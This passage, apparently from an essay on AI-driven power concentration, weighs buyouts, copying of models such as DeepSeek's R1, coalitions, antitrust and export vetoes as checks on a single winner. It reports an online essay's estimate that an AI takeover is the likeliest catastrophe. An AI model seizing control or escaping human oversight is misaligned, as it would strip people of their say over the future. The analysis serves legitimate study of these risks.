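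Owners who think ahead will ask for even more. If each of the four expects the other three to sell, each can hope to earn 1,111 as the last competitor, so together they want 4,444. This problem doesn't arise with only two companies, because the buyer pays 1,111 and keeps 1,389, so both sides can gain from a deal.

A holdout has much less bargaining power when the buyer is also much better at the work. Suppose the leader still has no costs, but its last rival now has costs of 40 per unit. The rival earns only 44 a year, while removing it would raise the leader's profit by 322, so the leader can buy it for very little. An ally's price also collapses when the buyer no longer needs help to win. Because buyouts become cheap only once one competitor is far ahead, they are more likely to complete a victory than to cause it.

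A buyer may also take what it needs from a company without buying it. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI developer Inflection, including two of its founders, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly to license its technology. Inflection continued to exist but stopped competing to build leading models. This works with human staff, who can accept a better offer. Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* that an AI system would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to poach or bribe. A rich rival could not infiltrate a faction made up of such a system by paying individual members.

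### What could keep several powers in the contest

Copying has so far been quick. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. About four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on many mathematics and coding tests, and let anyone download it. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models. By comparison, Sytsma's central estimate is that a technology lead shrinks by about 15 percent a year, which means it takes more than four years to halve. That rate comes from older research on how fast business knowledge loses value.

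Open models do less to close the hardware gap. A faction that downloads a model but has a hundredth of the leader's chips can run only about a hundredth as many copies. Copying could also become harder if the leader kept its best systems for internal use, because rivals could not train on those systems' answers.

Weaker powers can also join forces against the leader. Niou and Ordeshook, in *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, modelled states that all want more of a resource that also helps them win wars, and asked when a balance of power could keep every state independent without anyone to enforce agreements. This could happen with the three factions A, B and C, whose strengths are 45, 35 and 20. If A and B conquer C and split its 20 units equally, A will have 55 and can then defeat B. B should therefore join the attack only if A gets no more than 5 of those units. If B can't be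 sure of that, it does better to defend C.

Coalitions like this can take a long time to succeed. Britain paid for several that failed before one defeated Napoleon, and a faction racing to build superintelligence may not give its rivals that many chances. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an online essay, describes two possible outcomes of a secret project. In one, the other nuclear powers discover it and threaten the leader until it agrees to a joint project. In the other, the leader offers them token concessions and uses the extra months to finish. The essay notes that after a defector revealed the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, two years passed before foreign inspections began.

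The essay's author thinks a period of rapidly shifting power can't last long. The author's personal guesses are about 25 percent for a stable multipolar outcome, about 17 percent for a unipolar outcome under human control, and about 58 percent for a catastrophe, usually an AI takeover. The author expects the leading project to try for sole control about two thirds of the time, but thinks such attempts end in disaster more often than not because they leave little time for safety work.

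Competition law can stop a company from buying its way to dominance. Nvidia agreed in 2020 to buy the chip designer Arm for $40 billion, then gave up in 2022 after American regulators sued and British and European ones raised objections. The law is slower against dominance that already exists. The United States sued Google over its search business in October 2020. Google had been paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default, including more than $26 billion in 2021. A judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had broken the law. In September 2025 he banned exclusive deals of this kind but let Google keep paying for default placement. The case took almost five years. Sytsma's fastest-growing leaders needed about twice that long on average to become 100 times as rich as their followers.

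Shah expects the law to keep limiting mergers among AI companies. Dai is less sure, since American law targets mergers that reduce competition, and two monopolies in different industries may not compete with each other. He admits he doesn't know this area of law well. He also expects governments to lose interest in limiting the size of companies if very large ones make their countries stronger.

Governments often stop foreign buyers for reasons that have little to do with price. In March 2018 President Trump blocked the chip company Broadcom, then based in Singapore, from buying its American rival Qualcomm for $117 billion, citing national security. A few months later Qualcomm abandoned its own $44 billion purchase of the Dutch chip maker NXP because China had not approved it. Both deals failed even though the buyers had the money. As long as the United States and China can each veto such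 deals, no company can easily buy control of the whole chip industry.

Inside a country, however, a government may promote consolidation. It could combine its AI companies into one national project, or take control of their compute in an emergency. Dai thinks authoritarian governments would centralise readily and military competition would push others to follow. Shah doubted that economic competition alone would have this effect, because a less efficient country doesn't go out of business as a company does. Dai answered that such a country would survive but have less and less say over the future. He also said that one reason to distrust his own argument is that many Western intellectuals once believed Soviet central planning would outperform markets.

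These forces seem strong enough to stop any company from buying control of the world under today's laws and at today's pace of change. They are much weaker against a leader whose technology improves itself, because courts, coalitions and imitators all need time to respond. State control might also leave two or three national powers in place of many companies. A few governments, or the AI systems they rely on, would then decide most of what money could buy.

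### Selling to a future winner

If competition through money produces a single winner, that winner will have little reason to pay anyone, so money will lose its influence over it. The other factions' money will have lost much of its value before then. A leader with 100 times its rivals' income can outbid them all in an auction for chips, and they can't pay it enough to change its plans.

Suppliers may help the leader take over even if they can see it coming. Say ten chip makers can each earn 5 by selling to the leader, and each sale raises the chance of a takeover by 2 percentage points. Every chip maker would lose 100 in a takeover. Each sale therefore loses the seller only 2 on average, so selling looks worthwhile. But if all ten sell, the chance of a takeover rises by 20 percentage points, and each chip maker loses 20 on average in order to earn 5.

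The chip makers would do better to agree on a limit, but each could still gain 3 by breaking it. The leader could also tempt one of them by offering more than the usual price. A government could enforce the limit among its own companies. If the chip makers were in several countries, their governments would face the same temptation.
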